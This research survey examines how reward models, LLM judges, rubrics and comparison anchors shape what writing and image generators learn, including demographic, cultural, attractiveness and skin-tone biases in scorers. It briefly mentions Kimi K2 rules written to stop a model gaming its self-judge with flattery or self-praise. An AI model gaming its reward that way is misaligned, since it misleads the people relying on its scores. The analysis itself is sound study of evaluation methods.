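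Larger models agreed more with annotators overall but were no better at using the instruction. Elle tried three ways of describing a group to reward models and also found that most of the models matched the group better without the description.

### Taste in images, by group and by country

Tests on images come closer to measuring taste. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with 438 people who had rated 31,220 photographs. The models' judgements of technical quality and overall appeal were often closest to those of women, people aged 22 to 25 and people with a university education. The study compared gender, age and education separately, so it doesn't show that young, university-educated women are the closest match. Here too, describing the rater in the prompt often made the bias worse. When naming the emotion a photograph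 evoked, the models were closer to women's answers by default but shifted towards men's when the prompt specified a gender.

Differences between countries can be larger. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture from five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures. The questions were ones on which the two cultures were likely to differ. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Raters within each group agreed well, with alphas of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese (1 is perfect agreement). But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so a judge that matched the average of all ten people would represent neither group.

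Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, were closer to the Chinese raters than to the American raters. They missed the Chinese average by 1.03 points on a five-point scale and the American average by 1.37. The whole difference came from images of Chinese subjects, where they missed the Chinese average by 0.94 points and the American average by 1.83. On American subjects, the models were slightly closer to the Americans. Models from both American and Chinese developers were closer to the Chinese raters overall, and the developer's country changed the size of the difference by only about 0.1 points.

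Judge models rarely gave either of the two lowest ratings, and Lee and colleagues had deliberately included many images that divided the groups, most of which the Chinese raters happened to rate more generously. A different selection of images could reverse the result, so it does not show that judge models reflect Chinese taste.

The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with the Chinese raters' than with the Americans'. Generosity alone can't explain this, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't change a correlation. This matters for training with GRPO, which cancels a judge's overall severity but not its ranking of the drafts. Asking the models to answer as Americans helped only a little. On images of Chinese subjects, only one of the six models moved past the midpoint between the two groups, and it moved back when the researchers added scored examples.

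The language of the prompt can matter as well. *Beyond Correctness* found that some judges did much better in one language than in another, and *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored inconsistently when the prompt's language changed. The second paper suggests that the main language of a model's training text is responsible. Grouping people by country is also crude, because national averages can hide the views of minorities, as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges.

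### The ratings behind a filter for a billion images

A scorer can influence an image generator before reward training starts if it is used to select the generator's training data. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor predicts how much people will like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit, applied it to a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI used this dataset to train the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a cut-off that researchers often treat as a sign of high quality.

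Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the predictor's standard to the people who supplied it. Schuhmann had trained the predictor on three sets of images.

| Images | Number | Raters | Median ratings per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site | 255,530 | Members of the site | 201 |
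| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Web images for teaching the predictor about text and logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Fifty volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found through LAION's chat server, Schuhmann said he chose the predictor's design by looking at its results and balanced the three sets according to his "subjective taste".

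The photography contests set themes, such as skyscapes, and members voted on how good a picture was for its theme. The researchers who first collected these votes warned against interpreting them without considering the theme. They found that unconventional photographs divided voters most. They published the full spread of votes for each picture, but the predictor learned only the averages, which don't show that disagreement.

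Taylor and colleagues then examined what the predictor selected. Captions mentioning women appeared above the 6.5 cut-off more often than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also did better than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. Above the cut-off, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays" and 20 contained "lesbian" or "lesbians".

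Captions are indirect evidence of what an image shows. People seldom mention that a subject is White, and the 9,617 captions above the cut-off that contain "white" or "whites" must include many descriptions of colours. The counts also don't prove that the predictor responds to the presence of women itself, because many of the top images came from sites where photographers and artists display their work, and portraits there may show women more often.

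The team also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections. Taylor and colleagues see this as evidence of an "imperial gaze". But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images scored that high, and their median score was the lowest in the museum. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. Much of the pattern seems to reflect a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects, as the team partly acknowledges.

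Among paintings on WikiArt, an online encyclopedia, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, passed the cut-off, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling the predictor a measure of photorealism, but a preference for recognisable landscapes, streets and portraits fits the results better. Photorealism may be too narrow a label because Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones, and Japanese woodblock prints are not photorealistic.

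This kind of audit shows what a filter keeps from a real collection, and so what a generator trained on the filtered data will learn from. It cannot isolate which feature of an image produced its score.

### Attractive faces

Newer image scorers learn from people's comparisons of generated images, and those comparisons may depend on more than image quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Some were asked to rank by fidelity or quality, others by aesthetic preference. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Of those two, people tended to rank the face they considered more attractive higher. This happened under both instructions, though more strongly for aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness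 after ranking, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings.

To test whether scorers had learned the same habit, the team took 100 portraits and used a model to edit 40 attributes one at a time, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness. In four of the five tested scorers that were trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score of any attribute: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. In the fifth, ImageReward, it came fourth, at 0.30. ImageReward's instructions to raters stressed fidelity and a match with the prompt over personal liking, which may explain the difference.

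The team used two other scorers as controls, and attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for either. One control was CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Several of the preference scorers are versions of CLIP trained further on human comparisons, so the difference probably comes from that training.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was the other, weaker control. Mannering and colleagues describe it as not trained on human preference data, but it did learn from human ratings, so it can show only that such ratings don't always produce this bias. They saw no pattern in the attributes it favoured. However, blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows raised its scores and a moustache lowered them, which is consistent with the preference for women in the caption audit.

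Editing a face to make it more attractive can also change other things, including the quality of the image. To check for this, the team used HPSv3 to score two collections of real faces. HPSv3 was the only one of the five scorers that had trained on any real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. The bias exists, but it is smaller than the edited portraits suggest.

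Optimising for these scores can magnify their biases. When researchers asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", the results averaged 0.15 on a scale of predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1. The researchers then adjusted the generator's random starting noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score, and average attractiveness rose to 0.87. The score is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but here it rose as the images moved away from it. Fine-tuning two other generators on preference scores also made faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

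### Race and skin tone

Whether image scorers appear to favour particular races depends heavily on how researchers test them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used sets of generated images that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

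The team also had a generator optimise for these scores, starting from images of non-White people and using prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" that didn't mention race. After optimisation, a classifier labelled the subject White in 89.2% of cases for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images that started with a White subject nearly always kept one. Using a different classifier, Mannering and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on PickScore often turned non-White faces White.

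Abdel Magid and colleagues note that their matched images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, any of which might affect the score. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) controlled for such differences by changing only the lightness of the skin pixels in each image. The test covered 54 generated faces and 210 real photographs, each in its original form and in six altered versions, three lighter and three darker.

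The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor strongly favored darker skin on the generated faces. Xu's measure, which is negative when darker versions score higher, was −0.211 on these faces and +0.032 on the real photographs, where the predictor slightly favored lighter skin. Xu also simulated the common practice of generating four images and keeping the one with the highest score. The next table shows how much this changed the skin tone of the selected faces compared with choosing at random. Negative numbers mean darker skin, and 26 degrees is about one step on a standard six-step scale.

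| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1° | +0.2° |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On real faces, only the small shifts for HPSv2 and PickScore were statistically significant. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and PickScore mostly gave the unaltered photograph a higher score than versions in which Xu had made the skin lighter or darker. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin reduced their scores by a similar amount, so the alteration itself probably lowered the scores, rather than the skin tone. HPSv2 and ImageReward didn't show this pattern consistently.

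Xu attributes the large effect on generated faces to how the generator renders people with different skin tones. That can't fully explain the effect, because each comparison used versions of the same image. Perhaps generated portraits tend to be too bright and darkening them slightly improves them, but the experiment didn't test this.

Xu's results don't contradict the racial rankings that Abdel Magid and colleagues found, because lightening or darkening the skin leaves hair and facial features unchanged and so could miss a preference for one race over another. Matched sets can detect such a preference, but the sets Abdel Magid and colleagues used were generated, and Xu's results show that a scorer may behave differently on real faces. A filter for web photographs therefore needs testing on real images. But a scorer used as the reward for an image generator scores only generated images, so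 a bias that appears only on generated faces can still change what the generator learns to produce.

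## Who writes the rubric, and what it leaves out

When a scorer is trained only on ratings, its standard isn't written down, so researchers have to infer it from the scores. A rubric puts the standard into words and gives whoever writes the rubric direct control over what training rewards, because a quality that no criterion covers adds nothing to the score.

### From a list of criteria to one number

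Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a simple way to turn a rubric into a reward. A judge model checks a response against each of k criteria and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If criterion j has weight w_j and result c_j, then

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The team set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common pitfalls.

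Suppose a judge applies four criteria to two stories, and two developers weight the criteria differently.

| Criterion | Story A | Story B | First developer's weight | Second developer's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parts form a satisfying whole | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The ending feels earned | Pass | Fail | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| There is meaning beneath the surface | Fail | Pass | 0.3 | 1.0 |
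| The story avoids clichés | Fail | Pass | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the first set of weights, story A wins by 0.77 to 0.62. With the second, story B wins by 0.88 to 0.50, although the judge's verdicts are the same. In training, this change of weights would reverse the signs of the two stories' advantages.

Repeating a criterion works like raising its weight. If the first developer added two optional criteria that restated the one about clichés, story B would win 0.69 to 0.63.

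Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. On medical and scientific questions, this worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they say can be brittle. But a single mark leaves the weighing of criteria to the judge, so the judge's preferences have more influence on the result.

Rubrics written for each question also worked better than one generic list. On a medical benchmark, a policy trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. A policy trained with rubrics written by a model scored 35.9% if the model had a reference answer when writing them, and 32.0% if it didn't. Stories have no reference answer, so a model writing rubrics for fiction has to work without one, as in the lower-scoring case.

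### Fourteen criteria from writing professionals

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known expert rubric for fiction in *Art or Artifice?*. They asked eight people who taught, studied or practised creative writing to propose measures of creativity in short stories, under four headings borrowed from a psychological test of creative thinking. The participants first worked without an example, then read a story from *The New Yorker* and refined their lists. Three of the researchers merged their 126 measures into fourteen yes-or-no questions.

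Ten other professionals then applied the questions to 48 stories, with three judging each story. Twelve of the stories had appeared in *The New Yorker*, and three language models of the time had written the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The table shows how often the magazine's stories passed and how well the professionals agreed across all 48, measured by kappa.

| Heading | What a story needs in order to pass | *New Yorker* pass rate | Agreement |
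| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Time is compressed or stretched in a balanced way | 94.4% | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Scene and summary are in balance | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Idiom, metaphor or allusion is sophisticated | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Fluency | The ending feels natural and earned | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Fluency | The parts form a unified, satisfying whole | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Flexibility | Perspectives are diverse, and any unlikeable characters convince | 72.2% | 0.44 |
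| Flexibility | Inner life and outward action are in balance | 91.7% | 0.32 |
| Flexibility | Turns are both surprising and appropriate | 88.9% | 0.39 |
| Originality | An average reader would take away an original idea | 75.0% | 0.66 |
| Originality | There are no clichés | 91.7% | 0.40 |
| Originality | The form is original | 63.9% | 0.41 |
| Elaboration | The world is believable to the senses | 94.4% | 0.33 |
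| Elaboration | Each character is as complex as the story needs | 61.1% | 0.31 |
| Elaboration | There is meaning on the surface and beneath it | 88.9% | 0.66 |

The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, and the models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%. Experts agreed only moderately on single questions, but their totals for each story had a correlation of 0.69. The wide range of quality probably raised that correlation, since the stories ran from one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate, to those by GPT-3.5.

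Fewer people shaped this rubric than the number of participants suggests. One lecturer proposed versions of ten of the fourteen criteria and was the only source for two of them, which cover endings and the balance between inner life and action. The participants also refined their measures on a story from *The New Yorker*, and the researchers then tested the criteria on twelve more stories from the magazine. The high pass rates therefore show that the criteria suit that magazine's fiction, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of fiction.

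Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their panel came from "highbrow" literary fiction, and they warn that the criteria may carry Western literary biases. None of the fourteen questions mentions humour. A story that stays with one character may score poorly on the question about perspectives. The question about endings doesn't suit work in the tradition of Brecht, whose plays deny the audience a comforting resolution, and the question about form may undervalue a story that uses a traditional structure skilfully, such as a myth.

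Using the rubric as a reward would let these omissions influence what the policy learns to write. With equal weights, a traditional tale told from one point of view could fail on perspective and form and earn at most 12/14, or 0.86, however well the policy wrote it. A draft that added a second narrator and an unusual structure could earn more without being a better story.

### A developer's house rules

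Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published some of its training rubrics in the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). For creative writing and other tasks without checkable answers, the model acted as its own judge, comparing its responses in pairs. Three core rubrics favoured clear and succinct answers, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or comments on the request. Two other rules, meant to stop the model from gaming the judge, forbade it from opening with praise for the user or explaining why its response was good. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular contexts, but the company did not publish them.

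The published rubrics describe a well-mannered assistant. None of them concerns plot, character or literary style, and the preference for removing unnecessary detail could discourage the sensory description that the writing professionals wanted. The unpublished rubrics may make up for this.

Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to rules that penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to rubrics that reward a single decisive answer. However, neither of the two published rules mentions hedging, so Moonshot must have interpreted them broadly or left something out of the list.

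Even the full list of rubrics would not show everything that influenced the judge's decisions. Moonshot first taught the model to judge using human and other preference data, and let it weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", although developers could make some rubrics mandatory. During training, Moonshot also kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, expecting this to improve its judgement of subjective ones.

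*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on the report, argues that a rough and incomplete rubric is better than none. Its main evidence is that Kimi K2 topped a creative-writing leaderboard. But the model's pretraining, preference data and size could also explain that result, so testing the claim requires comparing training runs that differ only in the rubric.

### When a model writes the criteria

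Developers can't write a separate rubric by hand for thousands of requests, so some have a model do it. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. For each request, the model listed 15 to 20 qualities to look for, merged them into five to eight, and described five to eight levels of performance for each. Merging was meant to stop near-duplicates from gaining extra weight.

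The scoring method itself, though, gives some qualities more weight than others. Each level covers two points, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. A quality with eight levels therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one with five, so describing a quality in more levels also gives it more weight.

Qwen3-32B also reworked the training requests, wrote five sample responses to each request in the first stage of training, and scored the policy's drafts. People wrote its instructions and reviewed the requests, but the detailed standard of good writing came from the model.

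On WritingBench, the usual measure, a four-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.681 to 0.863, above the 0.788 of Qwen3-32B itself. WritingBench also uses a model to score each text against criteria written for that request, and the Writer-R1 policy receives a rubric before it writes. Some of the gain may therefore come from skill at meeting explicit criteria, which readers may not value. Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement held with other evaluators, and they had four experts assess the writing.

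Another approach derives the criteria from the policy's weaknesses. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a stronger model's answer with the policy's answer to the same request, then used a model to write criteria based on what appeared only in the stronger answer. Critical criteria had a weight of three and optional ones a weight of one. The comparison can find what the policy lacks, but it gives no credit for anything the policy does better than the stronger model.

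QUBRIC favours what it calls constitutive criteria, which contain all the knowledge a judge needs to apply them. One of its examples requires an answer to say that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonds, so the judge only has to check whether that explanation is there. By contrast, a criterion that just requires a scientifically accurate explanation is presupposing, because the judge must already know what is accurate.

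Most of the fourteen criteria for fiction are presupposing in this sense. One is whether a story has meaning beneath its surface, which a judge can decide only if they can already recognise such meaning. Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate this criterion with Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple discuss an abortion without naming it. A constitutive version could require that the couple never name the abortion. That would be easy to check, but nearly every other story with a hidden meaning would fail.

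QUBRIC gets round this problem by rewriting open-ended requests as specific scenarios with a definite core answer. After training on these, the policy scored 58.9 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, up from 51.6. After rubric training on the original requests, it scored 51.2, which suggests that using a rubric isn't always better than using none. Narrowing the requests evidently helped, but it also removes some of the freedom that makes creative writing a matter of taste.

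### Can one person's taste be written down?

In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) describes giving Claude a rubric based on her own editing standards. She now has Claude comment on her drafts. She reports that it used to tell her to remove language that was too casual, but now treats slang as part of her voice and points out where her reporting is thin. She considers it as good as many human editors she has worked with.

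Sun blames poor rubrics for much of what is wrong with how AI companies evaluate writing. A writing evaluator at Scale AI told her about being asked to measure tone by counting exclamation marks and to grade fan fiction on factuality. She argues that better experts could put their taste into words and teach it to a model.

Her own editor supports this to some extent, but its task is easier than a reward's. It only has to satisfy one person, who can ignore bad advice, and its comments are based on her past writing as well as her stated criteria.

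*Art or Artifice?* found that experts using its rubric agreed moderately on individual questions, but that language models' answers had almost no relationship to the experts' majority verdicts, with average kappas of 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01. Sun also cites this paper, but wrongly reports that the models, like the experts, reached high levels of consensus with the rubric.

Those models date from 2023, and later ones can do better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, found that OpenAI's o3 chose the experts' favourite in 85.4% of pairs from the same collection of stories. But choosing the better of two stories is easier than answering fourteen questions about each, especially when one comes from *The New Yorker*.

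Even high agreement would not establish Sun's claim, which requires that the rubric capture what readers value. Agreement shows only that people apply the rubric in the same way. Two people who count the exclamation marks in a story will agree almost perfectly and learn very little about the story.

*Art or Artifice?* offers some evidence that its criteria match experts' preferences. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first of four in 89% of assessments, and the magazine's stories also passed more of the tests. But the experts ranked the stories after answering the fourteen questions, which could have influenced their rankings. Many other rubrics would also have separated the magazine's stories from the models'. The study had no lay readers, so it can't show whether the criteria match what most people enjoy.

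### What a rubric loses from an expert's verdicts

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tests this more directly by comparing training on an expert's verdicts with training on a rubric made from them. The expert was a model, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a detailed critique of each short story and then scored it out of 100. The policy and the non-expert grader were both based on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the scores of the policy's stories by 39 points.

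The researchers then measured how much of that improvement the cheap grader could recover. To make a rubric, a strong model read ten stories with critiques from both graders and wrote guidance to help the cheap grader mark more like the expert. The researchers generated 20 rubrics, kept the three that brought the cheap grader's marks closest to the expert's on other stories, and repeated the process as the policy changed.

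| What the cheap grader received | Share of the improvement recovered |
| --- | --- |
| The expert's general instructions | 8% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's verdicts | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80% to 100%, depending on the amount of data |

The rubrics achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Either they left out much of what the expert valued, or the small grader couldn't apply them well. A second experiment, on plans for AI safety research, used a stronger grader, Claude Haiku 4.5. Rubrics recovered about 35% of the improvement, no better than the 39% from the general instructions, while fine-tuning recovered all of it. This makes it less likely that the grader's weakness alone explains the shortfall.

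In the story experiment, fine-tuning the grader on only the expert's written comments, without the scores, recovered about 80% of the improvement, as much as full critiques did with the same amount of data. So the expert's taste could largely be put into words, but it took thousands of comments on particular stories, and a short list of general rules lost most of it.

A human expert's taste might be harder or easier to summarise than a model's, but stated criteria mostly did not help Lin and colleagues reproduce human experts' scores.

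### Learning from choices and edits

Some companies that supply training data doubt that rubrics can teach taste at all. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, argues this in Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*. Surge has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells a service in which poets and other professionals compare a model's outputs and comment on them. Its head of training environments, Nick Heiner, acknowledges that the result also depends on the taste of the staff who organise the experts. These staff choose whom to recruit, what instructions to give and whose choices count for more. The client's team then makes further decisions about what is good.

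Professional editing is another source of judgements without stated criteria, because a reward model can learn from edits without the editors explaining them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They treated each edited version as better than its original, and trained reward models on these pairs and on quality scores for both versions.

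The best reward model averaged 74.3% accuracy across five sets of writing comparisons, against 64.3% for o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. Much of its lead came from recognising AI text. It scored 99.8% on a set that compared human writing with AI writing, but a commercial AI detector scored 100% on that set without judging quality. Another set came from the same collection of edits as its training data. On the other three sets, the reward model averaged 66.3% and o3 averaged 70.8%. The model learned the typical faults of AI prose from the edits, but gained no general advantage over a strong judge like o3.

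One of those three sets contained votes by ordinary LMArena users, and the reward model scored 51.0% on it, about the same as guessing. No judge in the comparison reached 60% on these votes, so they may be noisy or reflect more than writing quality. Still, a developer who trained on the professional edits would have little reason to expect the result to please those users.

The team also tested the reward model on 100 new AI drafts. They generated 20 edits of each draft and had nine professional writers rank the original, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. On average, the writers preferred the highest-scoring edit, and overall they agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons. When two scores differed by more than three points on the ten-point scale, an individual writer agreed with the model about 80% of the time. When the scores differed by half a point or less, agreement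 fell to 55%, and drafts by the same policy will often score that close together.

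## How comparison answers and scored examples shift a judge's scale

A rubric can state what a good story needs without settling how good a story must be to earn 8 out of 10. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, argues for comparing texts instead of scoring them because an absolute score like this is ambiguous without a fixed reference.

An anchor gives the judge a reference point. Developers can have the judge compare each draft with an anchor, put a scored anchor in the judge's prompt, or show the judge a score the draft received earlier. Each method can change the judge's verdicts even if the rubric and the drafts stay the same.

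### Rewarding wins against fixed answers

Wang and colleagues, who rewarded answers by their number of wins, tried two kinds of opponent. In one version, the policy's drafts for a request compete with each other. In the other, every draft meets the same anchors, and

reward = α × number of anchors the draft beats

The main experiments used eight drafts, eight anchors and an α of 0.1, so a draft that beat five anchors received a reward of 0.5. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged, so α matters only if training adds another reward. Some runs added a point for correct formatting, and α set how much each win counted relative to that point.

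The anchors came from a reference policy, a fixed model that training doesn't update. Wang and colleagues argue that if the current policy wrote the anchors, they would improve as it did, so a draft of unchanged quality would get a lower reward later in training.

This argument is weaker than it looks with GRPO. If stronger opponents reduce every draft's wins in a group by about the same number, subtracting the group's mean cancels the reduction. Fixed anchors have the opposite problem, since a policy that improves enough will beat them all.

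The results don't clearly favour either version. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, training with the smaller of two judges gave 36.4% when drafts competed with each other and 35.8% with fixed anchors. With the larger judge, the figures were 38.7% and 39.4%. Comparing every pair of eight drafts takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each draft with eight anchors takes 64, so using anchors takes fewer comparisons only if there are three anchors or fewer.

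Li and colleagues, like *Writing-Zero*, instead pick the opponent at random from the same group of drafts. This keeps the opponent close to the policy's own level, but sometimes it is the best or worst draft in the group. If the judge ranks eight drafts consistently and returns only wins and losses, this happens in a quarter of groups. The other seven drafts then all lose or all win, so the comparisons don't show which of them are better.

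### Strong, middling and weak anchors

The four New Year greetings from the earlier example show how much an anchor's strength matters. Suppose the judge still ranks them A, B, C, D, but now compares each draft with a single anchor, and the draft scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Draft | Advantage, all pairs compared | Strong anchor (only A wins) | Middling anchor (A and B win) | Weak anchor (only D loses) |
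| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, family memory | 1.34 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| B, fresh image | 0.45 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| C, graceful, general | −0.45 | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0.58 |
| D, set idioms | −1.34 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

The judge has the same preferences in every column, but the choice of comparison changes what the policy learns. With the strong anchor, training discourages B as much as D, although the judge ranks B second. With the weak anchor, training encourages C, which comparing all pairs would discourage. Using all three anchors together would give the drafts 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins and restore the advantages in the first column. Using several anchors therefore helps most when they differ in strength.

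If an anchor beats every draft or loses to them all, the rewards are tied and the group teaches the policy nothing. Suppose each of eight drafts beats the anchor with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(no signal) = (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

| Chance that a draft beats the anchor | Groups that teach nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 85.1% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 43.0% |
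| 0.98 | 85.1% |

When the probability of a win is 0.02, nearly all the groups that provide a training signal contain exactly one win. The winning draft then has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven have −0.38 each. This pushes the model strongly towards one draft, and when wins are so rare, many of them could be the judge's mistakes.

The independence assumption is reasonable only within a single request, because some requests are harder for the policy than others. If the policy beats the anchor 2% of the time on half of the requests and 98% of the time on the other half, its overall win rate is 50%, but 85% of groups still provide no training signal. A developer who checked only the average would think the anchors were well chosen.

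Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, deal with this by giving each request its own series of anchors. They collected answers from the untrained policy and from four generally stronger models, and a judge model ranked them by score. Training starts with the lowest-scoring answer as the anchor, which is about as good as the policy's own. The policy gets a reward of 1 for beating the anchor, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after a win the next answer in the series becomes the anchor.

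A seven-billion-parameter model already trained on writing examples improved from 83.71 to 87.23 on WritingBench. Lei and colleagues had also selected requests on which the policy was furthest behind the best answer, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the moving anchors. The method also depends on the judge model that ranked the answers, because its rankings determined which answers counted as stronger anchors.

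### Which anchors rank models best

The largest study of anchor choice is about testing models rather than training them. Popular benchmarks compare every model with one anchor model, often a very strong or a very weak one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) checked this practice on 750 requests, 250 of them for creative writing. Five judges compared the answers of 22 models in every possible pair, making 866,250 comparisons. The team then used each model in turn as the only anchor and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

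Models from the middle of the ranking made better anchors than those at the top or bottom. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.14 in Kendall's tau. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests gave little information about how the others compared.

The arithmetic resembles that of the training groups. If two answers independently beat the anchor with probability p each, their results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 4% when p is 0.02. The judges in this study could also call a win slight or clear, which let the best anchor separate a pair of models on 61% of requests. Using o3 as the anchor separated them on 45%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, reliably detecting a small difference between two models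 would take 1,372 requests, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the rankings' correlation with human votes by 0.18, while switching from the worst anchor to the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

The study trained no models, so applying this result to training is an inference. It compared 22 different models and averaged over hundreds of requests, whereas a training step compares a few similar drafts for one request. The averaging also hides cycles, which could matter more in training. In a cycle, a judge prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, yet prefers B to A. Don-Yehiya and colleagues assume that cycles mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark, but they may not cancel out within one group of drafts.

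They also point out that an anchor is middling only relative to the models being compared. In training, a middling anchor would be one the policy beats about half the time on a given request. An admired work would probably be much too strong an anchor for most policies.

### When a shift in scores matters

Anchors can also change the marks a judge gives to single texts. If every draft's mark moves by the same amount, GRPO cancels the change, just as it cancels a judge's severity. But a change that affects some drafts more than others can alter their ranking, and therefore what the policy learns.

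The order in which a judge reads two texts can affect all drafts equally or favour some over others. Lei and colleagues always show the policy's text second, the less favoured position, which makes wins rarer but puts every draft at the same disadvantage.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), on training image generators, describes a setup that disadvantaged some images more than others. The judge saw each pair of images in only one order, with the image from earlier in the group always first. The image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons. The average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's place in the group had nothing to do with its content. Generators trained this way did 3.84 points worse than those trained with both orders. The paper describes this gap as consistent with the judge's bias toward the first image,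 but does not claim to have proved the cause.

Even a shift that moves every draft's mark by the same amount can create ties if the marks have a ceiling or the judge only passes or fails drafts.

### Scored examples in the prompt

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether one scored example helps a judge find the best of four answers. The judge, GPT-5.4, marked each answer from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a failure. The test covered accuracy, relevance, mathematics, following instructions and safety, but not literary quality. GPT-5.4 had also scored the example, so the score did not reflect an outside opinion.

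| What the judge saw | Best answer found |
| --- | --- |
| No example | 71.7% |
| A good answer with its score | 72.4% |
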